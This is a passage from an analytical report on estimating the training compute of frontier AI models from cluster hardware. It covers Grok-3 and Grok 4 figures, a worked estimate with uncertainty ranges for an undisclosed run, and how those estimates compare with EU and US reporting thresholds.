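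Another set of inputs fits the dates better. R&D World reports that Grok-3 took around 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 chips. Reaching 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would have required an implausible 65 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak or a plausible 32 percent of their 8-bit peak. So if both the hours and the total are about right, xAI probably used 8-bit numbers for much of the run. With 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization, the same hours would give only 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

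Epoch AI's estimate for the next model, Grok 4, also favors the shorter run. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, a figure it scaled up from Grok-3. Grok-3 should therefore have taken fewer, but the 134-day run would have needed 322 million. Epoch warns that its estimates rely largely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague". It also estimates that Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but it calculated this from the same H100-hours, so it isn't separate evidence.

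Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* also reports Musk's claim that pretraining Grok-3 took ten times as much computing power as Grok-2. That ratio helps only if Grok-2's compute is known, and xAI disclosed little about that model's hardware. A total of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3 would imply about 4.6 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B. This is plausible, but it doesn't confirm either number.

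The size of the site could have misled an analyst too. Pilz and colleagues rated Colossus at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. An analyst who assumed that all of them worked on Grok-3 for 134 days would have doubled the estimate to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although xAI installed half of them only during or after the run.

### An estimate for an undisclosed run

Suppose a developer trains a model for about 90 days in one building the size of those at Abilene, with 105 MW of IT power and room for about 50,000 GB200 GPUs. The conventional calculation assumes that the run uses all the GPUs at 40 percent utilization. If each GPU has a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

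The disclosed runs suggest that this is too high. Meta used two thirds of its cluster, and none of the four runs reached 40 percent utilization overall. A better central estimate assumes that 70 percent of the chips work on the run at 30 percent utilization:

**50,000 × 0.7 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds = 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

The next table gives a low and a high value for each input, with its effect on the total.

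| Input | Low | Central | High | Multiplies the total by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IT power | 75 MW | 105 MW | 147 MW | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Chip type, in H100e per MW | 720 | 1,200 | 1,410 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Share of the building's chips | 50% | 70% | 100% | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Duration | 60 days | 90 days | 135 days | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Utilization, as a share of 16-bit peak | 15% | 30% | 60% | 0.5 to 2.0 |

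The range for power is the typical error of Epoch's cooling model. For chip type, the low value is a building full of H100s, and the high value is Epoch's estimate for Google's newest building at Omaha. For utilization, the low value of 15 percent is close to Beam's result. The high value, 60 percent of the 16-bit peak, is the same speed as 30 percent of the 8-bit peak, so this row also covers the choice of number format. The ranges for share and duration are judgments based on past runs.

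If every input were at its low value, the total would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and if every input were at its high value, it would be 1.4 × 10²⁷. Those totals differ by a factor of almost 70. If the errors are independent, the combined range is much narrower:

| | Training compute |
|---|---:|
| Low | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Central | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| High | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Cunningham provides a rough outside check. He calculates that 50,000 GB300s could "theoretically" complete a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in around five days. Over 90 days, that pace would give 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the top of the range, as expected from a theoretical calculation.

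Utilization contributes the most uncertainty here, whereas for an entire campus the largest source was the share of the chips used for the run. An exact count of the chips in the building would remove the uncertainty about power and chip type, but the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. Disclosed GPU-hours would be more useful because they would settle both the share and the duration.

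The estimate is precise enough to place the run above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the run would exceed that threshold even with every input at its low value. But it can't show whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report, because that number falls inside the estimate's range.

The range also depends on the analyst having identified the right building. If the developer also used another site, for pretraining or reinforcement learning, the total could be above the high estimate. Epoch AI would probably class an estimate like this one as speculative, a category that allows a much wider margin of error.

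### Closed models of 2026

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of a closed 2026 model's compute that starts from its training cluster. Even for GPT-6 Astra, the best candidate, an analyst would have to guess the training duration, utilization and number format.

Estimates for other 2026 models mostly start from parameter and token counts, which works only when the developer publishes them. Cunningham puts Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 104 billion active parameters, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer, Moonshot, hasn't disclosed the number of tokens, so he used LongCat's figure of 35 trillion.

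Published work on hardware mostly describes capacity. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month by dividing its 16-bit performance by the computing rate that GPT-4 needed. Epoch AI estimates the total computing capacity each of five leading developers uses, but does not assign any of it to a particular model.
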